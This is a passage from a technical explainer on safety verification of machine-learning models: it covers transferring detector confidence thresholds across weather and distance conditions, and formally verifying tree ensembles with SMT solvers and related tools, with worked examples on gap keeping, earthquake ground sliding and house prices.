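Patel and Jung select the threshold on recordings from one condition, such as clear weather. They try candidates from the strictest upwards. A candidate passes if the data show that the detector meets the target, with a probability of error no higher than δ, which they set at 5%. They keep the last candidate before the first failure. This guarantee holds only for data like those used for the selection, so they then apply the threshold unchanged to recordings from another condition, such as rain. There they calculate a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections, which leads to one of three outcomes:

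- **Applicable:** the whole interval is at or below α. The carmaker can use the threshold in that condition if enough real cars still reach the planner.
- **Not applicable:** the whole interval is above α. The supplier can select another threshold, or the carmaker can restrict the operational design domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system.
- **Not determined:** the interval includes values on both sides of α. The developers need more recordings and should treat the condition as unverified until they have them.

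If even the strictest candidate fails during selection, there is no threshold to transfer.

A separate threshold for rain brings back the problem of detection, because the car must sense when it is raining. Patel and Jung note that errors in the rain signal would then count towards the permitted risk. Distance is easier because the car can get it from the detector's bounding box.

### Results by frame and by recording

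When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer. At a limit of 10%, thresholds chosen at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred for at least one indicator and in at least four of five random divisions of the data. The thresholds always held in the opposite directions, from far to near and from rain to clear weather.

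The 10% limit was only exploratory, however, and the actual targets were 1% and lower. At 1%, no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. One near-to-far transfer failed in one of five divisions, and one far-to-near transfer failed in three. The only consistent failure was in a control experiment that moved a threshold from the nuScenes detector to the separately trained KITTI detector. At 0.1% and below, there was too little data to select any threshold.

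The transferred thresholds that succeeded at 1% kept at most 29% of the correct detections, which makes their success less reassuring. A frame with no accepted detections counts as error-free, so a detector could meet the target by rejecting every detection. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits how many real cars the system misses.

They also examined what had changed in the transfers that failed at 10%. The table shows how well the indicator separated correct from wrong detections (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) and how common wrong detections were before any rejection.

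| Transfer | Indicator | Separation | Share of wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |

At far distance, the indicator became less useful and wrong detections became more common. In rain, the indicator worked about as well as before, but wrong detections were more common and spread differently over the frames. Their share of accepted detections, averaged over frames, rose from 9% to 17%. A developer who checked only the separation score would have missed this failure. Rain may not be the only cause, since the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic.

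All of these results assume that frames are independent, but successive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show much the same cars from almost the same position. When Patel and Jung instead counted each continuous recording as one observation, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a clear answer. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit, so none showed that a threshold had failed.

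### How many recordings a test needs

A short calculation explains why so few tests gave an answer. Suppose each recording is either entirely free of accepted errors or entirely wrong, and the true share of wrong ones is just above α. The probability that one recording is clean is then about 1 − α, and the probability that n independent recordings are all clean is about (1 − α)^n. To claim that the detector meets the target, developers want this probability to be no higher than δ:

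(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so developers need at least 299 independent recordings to select a threshold. To test it in another condition they need 368, because δ is split equally between the two ends of the confidence interval. The reasoning is the same as for the distance test of emergency braking, with recordings in place of kilometres, except that α now stands for the limit instead of the probability of error.

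This is called the zero-failure bound because it assumes that no recording contains an accepted error. A single error raises the number needed. The bound is a minimum for showing that a detector meets its target, but a few very bad recordings can be enough to show that it doesn't.

The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. Patel and Jung divided the recordings, which left 9 to 12 rainy ones for selection and a similar number for testing. Even a 10% limit would require 29 rainy recordings for selection and 36 for testing.

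Each recording lasts about 20 seconds, so 368 of them amount to only about two hours of rain. They need to come from many separate drives, because pieces of a single two-hour drive would all share the same vehicle, day and weather. Until developers have these recordings, they can't use the detector's performance in clear weather as evidence that it meets the target in rain.

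## Checking every possible input to a tree ensemble

Patel and Jung needed hundreds of recordings because a test on recorded data covers only the recorded inputs. A tree ensemble can be checked on every possible input without recordings, because its inputs fall into finitely many boxes with one output each, and a program can analyze all the boxes at once. The program needs a property, which is a rule the model must obey, and it finds only violations of that rule. Engineers who forget a rule get no warning, just as STPA doesn't reveal a hazard they left out at the start.

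### What developers can require

Consider an invented model that decides how large a gap, in metres, an automated car should keep to the vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the car's speed v, from 0 to 130 km/h, and the estimated road friction μ, from 0.1 (ice) to 1.0 (dry asphalt). In the formulas below, f(v, μ) is the model's output, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Developers could require any of these properties for all speeds and friction values in the two ranges:

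- Output bound: 0 ≤ f(v, μ) ≤ 150. The gap is never negative or absurdly large.
- Conditional threshold: v ≥ 100 ⇒ f(v, μ) ≥ 60. At high speed, the gap has a minimum.
- Compound condition: v ≥ 100 ∧ μ ≤ 0.4 ⇒ f(v, μ) ≥ 80. At high speed on a slippery road, the minimum is larger.
- Monotonicity: v₁ ≤ v₂ ⇒ f(v₁, μ) ≤ f(v₂, μ). Driving faster never shortens the gap.
- Limited sensitivity: |v₁ − v₂| ≤ 1 ∧ |μ₁ − μ₂| ≤ 0.01 ⇒ |f(v₁, μ₁) − f(v₂, μ₂)| ≤ 15. A small change in the inputs never changes the gap by more than 15 m.

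Monotonicity and sensitivity compare two inputs, so the program has to reason about two copies of the model, which usually takes longer.

Limiting sensitivity is also an awkward requirement for a tree ensemble, because its output changes only in jumps. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* points out that any classifier that uses more than one class has nearly identical inputs on either side of a class boundary. Every such classifier would therefore break a rule that tiny input changes never alter the class. The paper's tool, VoTE, avoids this problem by checking only the surroundings of chosen test inputs, so the check doesn't cover every possible input.

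Zhao and colleagues keep the whole input space but exempt inputs on which the model is unsure. They require two inputs x and x′ to get the same class only if each feature i differs by at most a tolerance εᵢ and the model's confidence c(x) exceeds a limit κ:

(|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i) ∧ c(x) > κ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead lets only selected features change. For example, if age is the selected feature in a credit model, the program looks for two applicants who differ only in age and get different decisions.

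### A model with one failing region

The invented model adds up the outputs of three trees:

- Tree 1 gives 20 for speeds below 60 km/h, 40 from 60 to below 100, and 60 from 100 upwards.
- Tree 2 gives 40 if the friction is below 0.3, and 10 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 15 if the speed is at least 110 km/h and the friction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This produces the following gaps in metres:

| Speed (km/h) | Friction 0.1 to below 0.3 | Friction 0.3 to below 0.5 | Friction 0.5 to 1.0 |
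|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to below 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 to below 100 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 to below 110 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 110 to 130 | 115 | 85 | 70 |

The model satisfies the output bound, since every gap lies between 30 and 115 m. It satisfies the conditional threshold, since the gap is at least 70 m from 100 km/h upwards. It is monotonic in speed, since the gap never decreases from one row to the next. But it violates the sensitivity rule, for example at 60 km/h, where the gap jumps by 20 m.

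The compound condition requires a gap of at least 80 m wherever the speed is at least 100 km/h and the friction is at most 0.4. The gaps there are 100, 115, 85 and 70 m. Only the 70 m gap is too short, and it occurs at speeds from 100 to below 110 km/h with friction from 0.3 to 0.4. Neither correction for slippery roads applies there, because Tree 2's requires friction below 0.3 and Tree 3's requires a speed of at least 110 km/h.

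The failing region's limits at a friction of 0.4 and a speed of 100 km/h come from the developers' rule. No tree splits at a friction of 0.4, and the model gives the same 70 m at 0.45, where the rule permits it. Just below 100 km/h, the gap is only 50 m, but the rule doesn't apply there. The trees produce the region's other two edges, at 110 km/h and a friction of 0.3.

### Turning the search into a formula

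With two features, a reader can find the failing region in a table. For larger models, engineers can use an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, give the solver a formula with three parts, where ¬ means "not":

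model ∧ ¬property ∧ domain

A solution to this formula is an input from the permitted domain for which the model breaks the property. For the gap model, the first part describes the trees:

- t₁ = if v < 60 then 20, else (if v < 100 then 40, else 60)
- t₂ = if μ < 0.3 then 40, else 10
- t₃ = if v < 110 then 0, else (if μ < 0.5 then 15, else 0)
- f = t₁ + t₂ + t₃

The second part negates the property. An implication fails only when its condition holds and its conclusion doesn't, so the negation is v ≥ 100 ∧ μ ≤ 0.4 ∧ f < 80. The domain is 0 ≤ v ≤ 130 ∧ 0.1 ≤ μ ≤ 1.0.

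Sato and colleagues write each path through a tree as a separate implication, such as v ≥ 60 ∧ v < 100 ⇒ t₁ = 40. Kumar describes the same model with nested if-then-else terms like those above.

A solver can then narrow down the possibilities without trying individual speeds. Since v is at least 100, t₁ is 60, so t₂ and t₃ must add up to less than 20. This rules out 40 for t₂, so t₂ is 10 and μ is at least 0.3. That leaves less than 10 for t₃, so it must be 0. With μ at most 0.4, Tree 3 gives 0 only for speeds below 110 km/h. The solver can return any input that fits, such as v = 105 and μ = 0.35, with a gap of 70 m.

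If the solver finds such an input, it reports "satisfiable", which means that the property fails, even though the word sounds like a pass. The input is a single counterexample, and engineers need further searches to extend it to a range of failing inputs.

If no such input exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property for the whole domain. That would happen here if the developers applied the 80 m rule only at speeds of 110 km/h and above. The proof covers only the model, so the car can still crash if it estimates friction badly or if 80 m is too short a gap. A solver may also run out of time before finding either a counterexample or a proof.

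### When the solver and the model round differently

A proof also depends on the formula exactly matching the program that runs in the car. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact numbers, while XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers, which can't represent every decimal. For instance, the closest 32-bit number to 0.3 is about 0.300000012.

Suppose an engineer copies this stored threshold into the formula but leaves the input exact. For μ = 0.3, the solver takes Tree 2's branch with the value 40, because 0.3 is smaller than 0.300000012. The real model first rounds the input to 0.300000012 as well, so the input isn't smaller than the threshold and the model takes the branch with the value 10. At 105 km/h, the formula then gives a gap of 100 m, which satisfies the property, while the model gives 70 m, which violates it.

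Kumar converts both thresholds and features to 32-bit values to prevent this. XGBoost also stores a constant, the base score, separately from its trees, and leaving it out of the formula shifts every output. The order of calculation can matter too, because dividing each tree's output before adding could round differently from dividing the total. According to *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, VoTE adds up the outputs of a random forest's trees and then divides by the number of trees, because scikit-learn does the same.

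As a last check, Kumar ran every counterexample through the actual XGBoost model. This catches false alarms, but not cases where the solver wrongly reports that no violation exists, because those leave no input to run. Engineers can guard against rounding in the sum by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a gap of at least 80.01 m, but this wouldn't catch a mismatched threshold like the one above.

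### Why the worst case is hard

Searching a single tree is easy. The method in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) can inspect the leaves one by one, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Combining trees makes the problem hard, even if each tree is tiny. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves this for feature sensitivity with trees that contain a single test each. Ahmad and colleagues had previously proved it for trees at least three tests deep.

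The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a target. No known method solves it quickly in every case. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number has a tree that outputs the number if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. Another tree, with its own switch, outputs −10.5 if the switch is on and −11.5 if it is off. The model's class depends on whether the total of the trees' outputs is positive or negative.

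If the number trees add up to exactly 11, the extra switch moves the total from −0.5 to +0.5 and changes the class. If they add up to 10, the total moves from −1.5 to −0.5, and if they add up to 12, from +0.5 to +1.5, so the class stays the same in both cases. So the extra switch can change the class only if some selection of the numbers adds up to the target, as 3 + 8 does here. A program that could always decide sensitivity quickly could therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

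This construction needs a separate feature for every number, but the worst-case time is manageable when there are few features. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time grows no faster than (2Kn)^d.

Kumar's model has 100 trees of depth 5, which would allow up to 2^500 combinations of paths. The trees have 2,380 leaves in total and therefore 2,280 tests, spread over four features. Even if all the thresholds differed and each feature had an equal share, the tests would divide each feature into 571 intervals and the input space into only 571⁴, or about 106 billion, cells. That is still a lot, but a solver can rule out most of them in groups, as the gap model example showed.

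### Methods built for tree ensembles

Unlike a general SMT solver, which has to infer the structure of the trees, other methods use that structure directly, often by treating the check as an optimisation problem. For the gap model, they would look for the smallest gap at speeds of at least 100 km/h and friction of at most 0.4. If the minimum is 80 m or more, the property holds.

Integer programming represents each test, such as v < 100, by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Other variables represent the leaves. Constraints ensure that each tree uses exactly one leaf and that the tests are consistent, so that if v < 60 is true, v < 100 is also true. The output is the sum of the selected leaves' values, which an optimisation program such as Gurobi can minimise.

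Varshney and colleagues speed this up for sensitivity checks. Two inputs that differ only in age reach the same leaf in every tree that doesn't test age, so those trees can't contribute to the difference in output. They add this as a constraint and have the program search for the largest difference first. On binary classifiers, their tool SViM was about eight times faster on average than the plain encoding.

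Clique search represents each leaf as a point in a graph and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other. Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common region, so a clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a combination that some input can reach. The method merges trees step by step and discards impossible pairs early. In the gap model, only five of the nine pairs of leaves from Trees 1 and 3 overlap.

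For large ensembles, the method stops merging at some point and adds up the best values of the merged groups, which gives a bound instead of an exact answer. On a 200-tree model for handwritten digits, the method took 12.6 seconds per image to bound how much the image could change without changing the model's prediction, compared with about 10 minutes with integer programming. Devos and colleagues object that each merge is exponentially harder than the last, so the method often stalls after a few steps, and that many merges don't improve the bound.

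To check an output bound, VoTE starts with a deliberate simplification called abstraction. It adds up the smallest leaf value from each tree, and separately the largest, ignoring whether any input can reach all the leaves in either sum. For the gap model, the sums are 30 and 115 m, which immediately proves that the output stays between 0 and 150 m.

The result can be too cautious. In the two-tree braking model from the first section, the smallest leaves are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. No input can reach both, because one requires a speed below 50 km/h and the other at least 90, and the true minimum is 2. But the estimate never leads to a false proof, and if it fails to prove the property, VoTE goes through the possible combinations one by one.

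Veritas, a tool by Devos and colleagues, uses a form of branch-and-bound search that builds combinations of leaves tree by tree, extending the most promising one first. For each partial combination, it estimates the final result optimistically by adding the best compatible leaf from every remaining tree.

In the gap model, Tree 1 must give 60. If Tree 2 gives 40, the total can't fall below 100. If Tree 2 gives 10, the total could fall to 70, so the search continues there. It finds that Tree 3 can give 0 and stops with a minimum of 70, without having to complete the combinations that contain the 40.

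Because every estimate is optimistic, Veritas can sometimes settle whether the property holds even if it runs out of time before finding the exact minimum. The property would hold if the lowest remaining estimate were 82 m, and it would fail if the search had already completed a combination with a gap of 75 m.

### How large the models can be

In 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* reported that VoTE was practical for up to 25 trees with a depth of up to 20 on data with few features. In one test, models predicted collisions between two vehicles from six inputs. For a random forest of 25 trees, VoTE took 42 minutes to check whether noise of up to 5% could change the predictions on the test set. The forest classified 94.5% of the test cases correctly, but only 29.6% of the cases passed the noise check.

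Tools can now check much larger ensembles. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that its integer-programming tool, Vikriti, solves most of the problems it was given within about 90 minutes, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with depths of up to 8 and hundreds of features. In 2026, Varshney and colleagues checked models with up to 800 trees. The 800-tree models had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and the deepest models, at depth 8, had 60 trees. SViM finished all 1,290 checks of binary classifiers within the one-hour limit per check, while the tool of Ahmad and colleagues ran out of time on 205 of them.

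The choice of method matters a lot at this size. Chandra and colleagues tested a model with 22 features. Gurobi solved the problem for every feature, in 29 seconds on average, while the SMT solver Z3 timed out on all 22. But their property compares three inputs, so the formula contains three copies of the model. Kumar's results show that Z3 can be fast enough for simpler properties and fewer features.

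How long a check takes depends on more than the number of trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that the time grew exponentially with model size, and that boosted ensembles seemed easier to check than random forests. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the training method. The models that were fastest to check were also less robust.

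### Unrealistic counterexamples and sudden reversals

An exhaustive search covers inputs that no one will ever encounter. In an example from Varshney and colleagues, an ordinary search on a model that recognises handwritten digits returned two meaningless blobs, which the model classified as a 3 and an 8. This proves that the model is sensitive to the changed pixels, but it gives little information about how the model classifies real handwriting.

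SViM therefore looks for counterexamples that resemble the training data. It prefers feature values that are common in the data. Common values can still form an impossible combination, such as an 18-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience, so SViM also excludes boxes that contain no data. Using both methods reduced the average distance between the counterexamples and the data from 0.57 to 0.17.

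The exclusions weaken the guarantee, however, because a search that finds nothing then proves the property only for the remaining boxes. Developers who worry about rare conditions may care most about the excluded boxes, so it makes sense to run the full search as well and use the realistic counterexamples to decide what to repair first.

Chandra and colleagues look for a different sign of trouble, which they call a glitch. Suppose a university's model rejects an applicant with a grade of 8.6, accepts one with 8.65 and rejects one with 8.7, although the three are otherwise identical. A single change of decision would be normal at a cut-off grade. Two changes in opposite directions within such a short interval are hard to justify. Formally, a classifier has a glitch if three nearby inputs differ in only one feature, with values x⁻ < x < x⁺, and

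f(x⁻) = f(x⁺) ∧ f(x) ≠ f(x⁻)

This method flags normal behaviour less often than an ordinary sensitivity check does. A sensitivity check searched near 2,200 test inputs of one model and found 258 violations. In 35 of these, nearby training data also had different labels, so the change of class was to be expected. Another 86 had too little data nearby to judge.

Glitches can also matter in practice. Chandra and colleagues found one in a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. It involved a feature that measures dents in the outlines of cells. More dents usually indicate a higher risk, but within a tiny range of the feature's values, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

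Some newer tools measure how widespread violations are instead of returning one example. Zhao and colleagues' method computes upper and lower bounds on the share of inputs that violate a fairness or robustness property, and tightens both as it runs. Naik and colleagues count the regions in which a model is sensitive to chosen features. Counting is harder than finding a single case, and the largest ensembles in their benchmarks have 100 trees.

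### Four rules for an earthquake model

Kumar used an SMT solver to check the earthquake model from the first section against rules from engineering. The ground had slid sideways by more than 0.3 m at 42% of the 7,291 sites. Each site has four features: the depth g of the groundwater, the distance ℓ to the nearest free face, the slope s of the ground and the peak acceleration p of the shaking. The model's score f is positive when it predicts sliding. Kumar tested four properties:

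- Rule A: g > 5 m ⇒ f ≤ 0. Where the groundwater is deep, the model should not predict sliding.
- Rule B: p₁ ≤ p₂ ⇒ f(g, ℓ, s, p₁) ≤ f(g, ℓ, s, p₂). Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- Rule C: ℓ > 2.5 km ∧ p < 0.35 g ⇒ f ≤ 0. Far from a free face and with weak shaking, the model should not predict sliding.
- Rule D: s < 0.1% ∧ ℓ > 2.5 km ∧ p < 0.35 g ⇒ f ≤ 0. This is rule C restricted to flat ground.

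In rules C and D, g is the acceleration of gravity. Any model that obeys C also obeys D, so checking D shows whether a violation of C persists where sliding is least plausible. The limits suit Christchurch and would need adjusting elsewhere.

For the original XGBoost model, the solver found a counterexample to each rule within a second. With groundwater at 5.001 m, for instance, the model gave a 52% probability of sliding. For rule B, raising the acceleration from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

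Kumar then tried to repair the model with monotone constraints, a training option that lets a feature move the output in only one direction. The constrained XGBoost model's score could only fall with deeper groundwater or a greater distance, and only rise with stronger shaking. Kumar also tested Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), which add up a step-shaped curve for each feature and tables for some pairs of features, so the solver can handle them in the same way.

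| Model | Accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost without constraints | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| XGBoost with three constraints | 69.3% | fails | proved | fails | fails |
| EBM without constraints | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM with shaking constrained | 70.5% | fails | proved | fails | fails |
| EBM with all four features constrained | 67.2% | fails | proved | proved | proved |

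The constraints repaired rule B in every model, as expected, because they enforce that rule. Kumar confirmed this for XGBoost by checking each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. The 100 checks took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for a direct comparison of two copies of the whole model. Checking trees separately can prove monotonicity but not disprove it, because a rise in one tree's output may outweigh a fall in another's.

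None of the repairs made a model satisfy rule A, although the violation in the most constrained EBM was small, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m. A monotonicity constraint controls the direction in which a feature moves the output, but not the output's level. Similarly, each tree in the invented gap model is monotonic in both speed and friction, yet the gap is still 10 m too short in one region.

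The constraints lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points. A model that always predicted "no sliding" would be right about 58% of the time, and the constrained model kept less than half of the original model's lead over that baseline. Part of the loss may be specific to Christchurch. The training and test sites come from the same earthquake, so an unconstrained model can gain accuracy from local patterns that might not hold in another earthquake.

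### What SHAP and a grid search missed

Engineers often inspect a model with SHAP, which splits a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Kumar applied it to a clear violation of rule A, in which the unconstrained XGBoost model gave a 91% probability of sliding at a site with groundwater at 5.65 m. Distance contributed +1.67 to the score, shaking +0.61, slope +0.52 and groundwater depth only −0.12.

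SHAP therefore ranked depth last of the four features, although depth is what makes the prediction a violation. An engineer who saw strong shaking on a slope near a free face might find the prediction reasonable. The ranking is accurate, since the model gives depth little weight here. An engineer who already had rule A in mind might even recognise the small SHAP value for depth as the problem. But SHAP has no access to the rule, and it explains only the predictions someone chooses to inspect.

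Testing many inputs can also miss violations. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid with 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points. About 33 million of them met the conditions of rule C, and none violated it. The grid search took 184 seconds, while the solver found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds.

The grid missed the violation because neighbouring grid points were more than 16 m apart, while the violation lies in a strip about 5 m wide, from 2.500 to 2.505 km from a free face, on almost level ground. A strip that narrow may matter little in practice, but the violation of rule A extends at least 0.65 m beyond the limit and includes a prediction made with 91% confidence. The solver returns "satisfiable" in both cases, so engineers have to measure the size of each failing region separately.

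## Extracting the full set of failing input ranges

When a model breaks a property, the solver returns a single input, such as v = 105 km/h and μ = 0.35 for the gap model. A filter that blocked only this input would be useless, because the gap is just as short at 105.1 km/h. Engineers could exclude each input from the formula and search again until the solver finds no more, but if speed and friction are 32-bit numbers, the failing region contains about 4.4 trillion combinations (1.3 million speeds times 3.4 million friction values). Finding them all at a thousand searches a second would take about 139 years.

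Sato and colleagues point out that retraining the model on the counterexamples can change the whole model and so create new failures elsewhere. They instead kept the model and described its violating inputs with a small number of boxes, which they call violation ranges. When they published the method at Hitachi in 2019, they knew of no earlier study that had extracted such ranges.

### Growing a box around a counterexample

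The method works like this:

1. Search the domain for a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, stop.
2. Start a box that contains only the counterexample.
3. Pick a feature and search the slice just above the box, one step wide. If the slice contains a violation, add the whole slice to the box. Otherwise, leave the box as it is and record the slice as clean.
4. Do the same just below the box, and then for every other feature. Repeat this round until a full round adds nothing.
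5. Cut the box along the edges of clean slices that it has swallowed, and drop any piece without a violation.
6. Exclude the original box from the search and go back to step 1.

Developers set the step as a fraction of the width of each feature's range. For the gap model, a step of one tenth is 13 km/h for speed and 0.09 for friction. Starting from v = 105 and μ = 0.35, the program first searches the slice from 105 to 118 km/h. This slice contains violations up to 110 km/h, so the program adds the whole slice to the box. It also adds the slices down to 92 km/h, up to a friction of 0.44 and down to 0.26, because they contain violations too. In the second round, none of the four neighbouring slices contains violations, so the final box covers speeds from 92 to 118 km/h and friction from 0.26 to 0.44.

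The program then adds a constraint to the formula that keeps the solver out of this box (∨ means "or"):

v < 92 ∨ v > 118 ∨ μ < 0.26 ∨ μ > 0.44

The solver finds no further violation, and the run ends after ten solver calls: one for the counterexample, eight for the slices and one for the final search.

The box contains the whole failing region, but about 79% of its area is acceptable. At 115 km/h and a friction of 0.35, for example, the model keeps a gap of 85 m, which satisfies the rule. With steps of a hundredth (1.3 km/h for speed and 0.009 for friction), the box runs from 99.8 to 110.2 km/h and from 0.296 to 0.404 in friction. About 11% of this box is acceptable, but the run takes 30 solver calls.

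Neither box fits exactly, because the steps don't depend on the trees' thresholds. The model's output can change only at a threshold, and the rule starts or stops applying only at its own limits. An engineer could therefore take the coarse box and test the strip between each edge and the next threshold or rule limit inside the box, for instance from 110 to 118 km/h. Each of the four strips contains no failures, so four more calls would trim the box to the exact failing region, for a total of 14. A model with hundreds of thresholds would need more calls, since many thresholds could lie within the last step.

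### Cutting away the clean parts

The clean slices in this example are all outside the box, so there is nothing to cut. That changes when the failing region isn't rectangular. If the developers extended the 80 m rule to friction values up to 0.6, the model would also fail from 110 to 130 km/h at a friction of 0.5 to 0.6, where it keeps only 70 m. Together with the failures between 100 and 110 km/h, these would form an L-shaped region.

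With steps of a tenth, the box again reaches 118 km/h in the first round. In the second round, the slice from 118 to 130 km/h contains no violations, because the box covers friction only up to 0.44. The box then grows to a friction of 0.53, and when the program searches the slice again, it finds violations at a friction of 0.5. The box expands to include the whole slice, even the part that had no violations before. It ends up covering speeds from 92 to 130 km/h and friction from 0.26 to 0.62.

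The program next cuts along the edges of the clean slice inside the box, at 118 km/h and a friction of 0.44. Suppose it cuts at 0.44 first. The upper piece contains violations, so the program keeps it. The second cut, at 118 km/h, separates a corner with high speed and low friction. The solver proves this corner clean, and the program drops it, leaving 84% of the box.

If the program makes the cuts in the opposite order, it drops nothing. The first cut, at 118 km/h, splits off a piece that covers the full range of friction and therefore contains violations. The second cut splits off the upper part of what remains, and that part also contains violations.

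The best order isn't known in advance, so the program tries several at random and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total volume. It can't try them all when there are many features, because a box with s features has 2s faces, which can be cut in (2s)! orders. That is 24 orders for two features but about 87 billion for seven.

### Why no violating input is left out

If the run finishes, every violating input in the domain lies in at least one of the final ranges. To see why, take any violating input x:

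1. The run ends only when the solver proves that no violating input exists outside the grown boxes. So x lies in at least one of them.
2. Consider the earliest box that contains x. If the program didn't cut this box, the box itself is a final range, and x is in it.
3. If the program did cut the box, the pieces together still cover all of it, so x lies in one of them. The program drops a piece only if the solver proves that it contains no violating input outside the earlier boxes. But x is such an input, because no earlier box contains it. The program therefore keeps the piece.

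The proof doesn't depend on how the boxes grow. A poor choice of steps makes the ranges too wide or the run too long, but it can't make a finished run miss a violation. The proof also holds if the solver times out while checking whether a piece is clean, because the program can keep that piece, and only the final search needs a definite answer.

Within the usual limits of a solver proof, this guarantee means that no failures of the chosen property remain unknown, which the road tests of ISO 21448 cannot achieve.

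The ranges contain every violating input, but they can also contain inputs that violate nothing, such as the car at 115 km/h.

### The house-price study

Sato and colleagues tested the method on an XGBoost model that predicts house prices from seven features, including the number of bedrooms and the sizes of the living room, ground floor and basement. The model had 100 trees with a depth of up to 3. Each feature's domain ran from its lowest to its highest value in the training data, and the step size was a hundredth of that range. They used Z3 as the solver.

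| Property | Solver calls | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the living room measures 7,000 or more, the price is at least 500,000 | 822 | 18 minutes | one range, cut into five |
| The price is above 50,000 | 1,097 | 12 minutes | two ranges, not cut |
| The price is below 10,000,000 | 1 | 1.5 seconds | proved |

For the first property, cutting reduced the volume of the range to 74% of the original. The program didn't cut the two ranges for the second property because it was set to cut only boxes that fill at least 10% of the domain. When the researchers lowered this limit to 0.1%, cutting reduced their volume to about 33% of the original. One of these two ranges covers living rooms of 7,283 to 7,948, where a price of 50,000 or less makes little sense.

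The range for the first property starts at a living-room size of 6,977, although only sizes from 7,000 upwards can violate the rule. This happens because the box grows in whole steps. One of the final pieces runs from 6,977 to 7,110, a width of 133, which appears to be exactly one step. The box had presumably grown down to 7,110, then took in the whole next slice because it still contained violations above 7,000. A filter built from this range would unnecessarily divert houses with living rooms of 6,977 to 6,999. An engineer could remove this strip without another solver call, since the rule doesn't apply there.

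The volumes are also a poor guide to how many real houses a filter would divert, because the domain includes every combination of feature values, however odd. One of the five pieces includes living rooms of 7,110 and more together with a ground floor of 290 and no basement, and few people are likely to ask for the price of such a house. Sato and colleagues report neither how many houses in their data fall inside the ranges nor what share of each range violates the property.

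### Trees, depth and a 24-hour limit

For the first two properties, the solver took more than 99% of the running time, so the size of the formula largely determines what is feasible. Sato and colleagues made the model larger until a run exceeded 24 hours:

| Property | Most trees (at depth 3) | Greatest depth (with 100 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price for large living rooms | 250 | 4 |
| Price above 50,000 | 180 | 4 |
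| Price below 10,000,000 | 320 | 14 |

The last property was the easiest to check because it holds, so one solver call is enough to verify it. The other two need hundreds or thousands of calls. Tree depth affects the run time most, because each extra level can double the number of paths through a tree. For the living-room property, going from depth 3 to depth 4 raised the time from 18 minutes to 4.7 hours. At depth 5, the run took about 70 hours after the researchers removed the time limit.

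The number of features had a weaker and less regular effect. The same property took 9.5 hours with 13 features but less than eight minutes with 14, perhaps because the 14-feature model happened to be easier to check. Sato and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for models with fewer than about 200 trees and tree depths below 5.

Developers can raise these limits by accepting wider ranges. Sato and colleagues repeated the runs for the second property with steps of a twentieth, fewer cuts and fewer cutting orders. For 180 trees, the time fell from 23.5 to 7.6 hours, but the total volume of the ranges almost tripled. For 100 trees, the time fell by only a third. The number of calls fell by almost three quarters, but each call took longer on average.

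If a run has to stop early, the ranges it has found are still correct, but the guarantee is lost because violations may remain anywhere outside them. Sato and colleagues suggest using inputs from these ranges as additional training data. Retraining brings back the risk of new failures, so engineers would have to check the retrained model from the beginning.

### Faster searches since 2019

The method works with any tool that can search a given region for a violation, so engineers can replace Z3 with a faster one. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues found in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that Veritas, the branch-and-bound tool for tree ensembles, vastly outperforms Z3 when checking models that choose an agent's actions. However, the space outside the earlier boxes is not itself a box, so a tool that accepts only box-shaped domains would have to search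 it in several parts.

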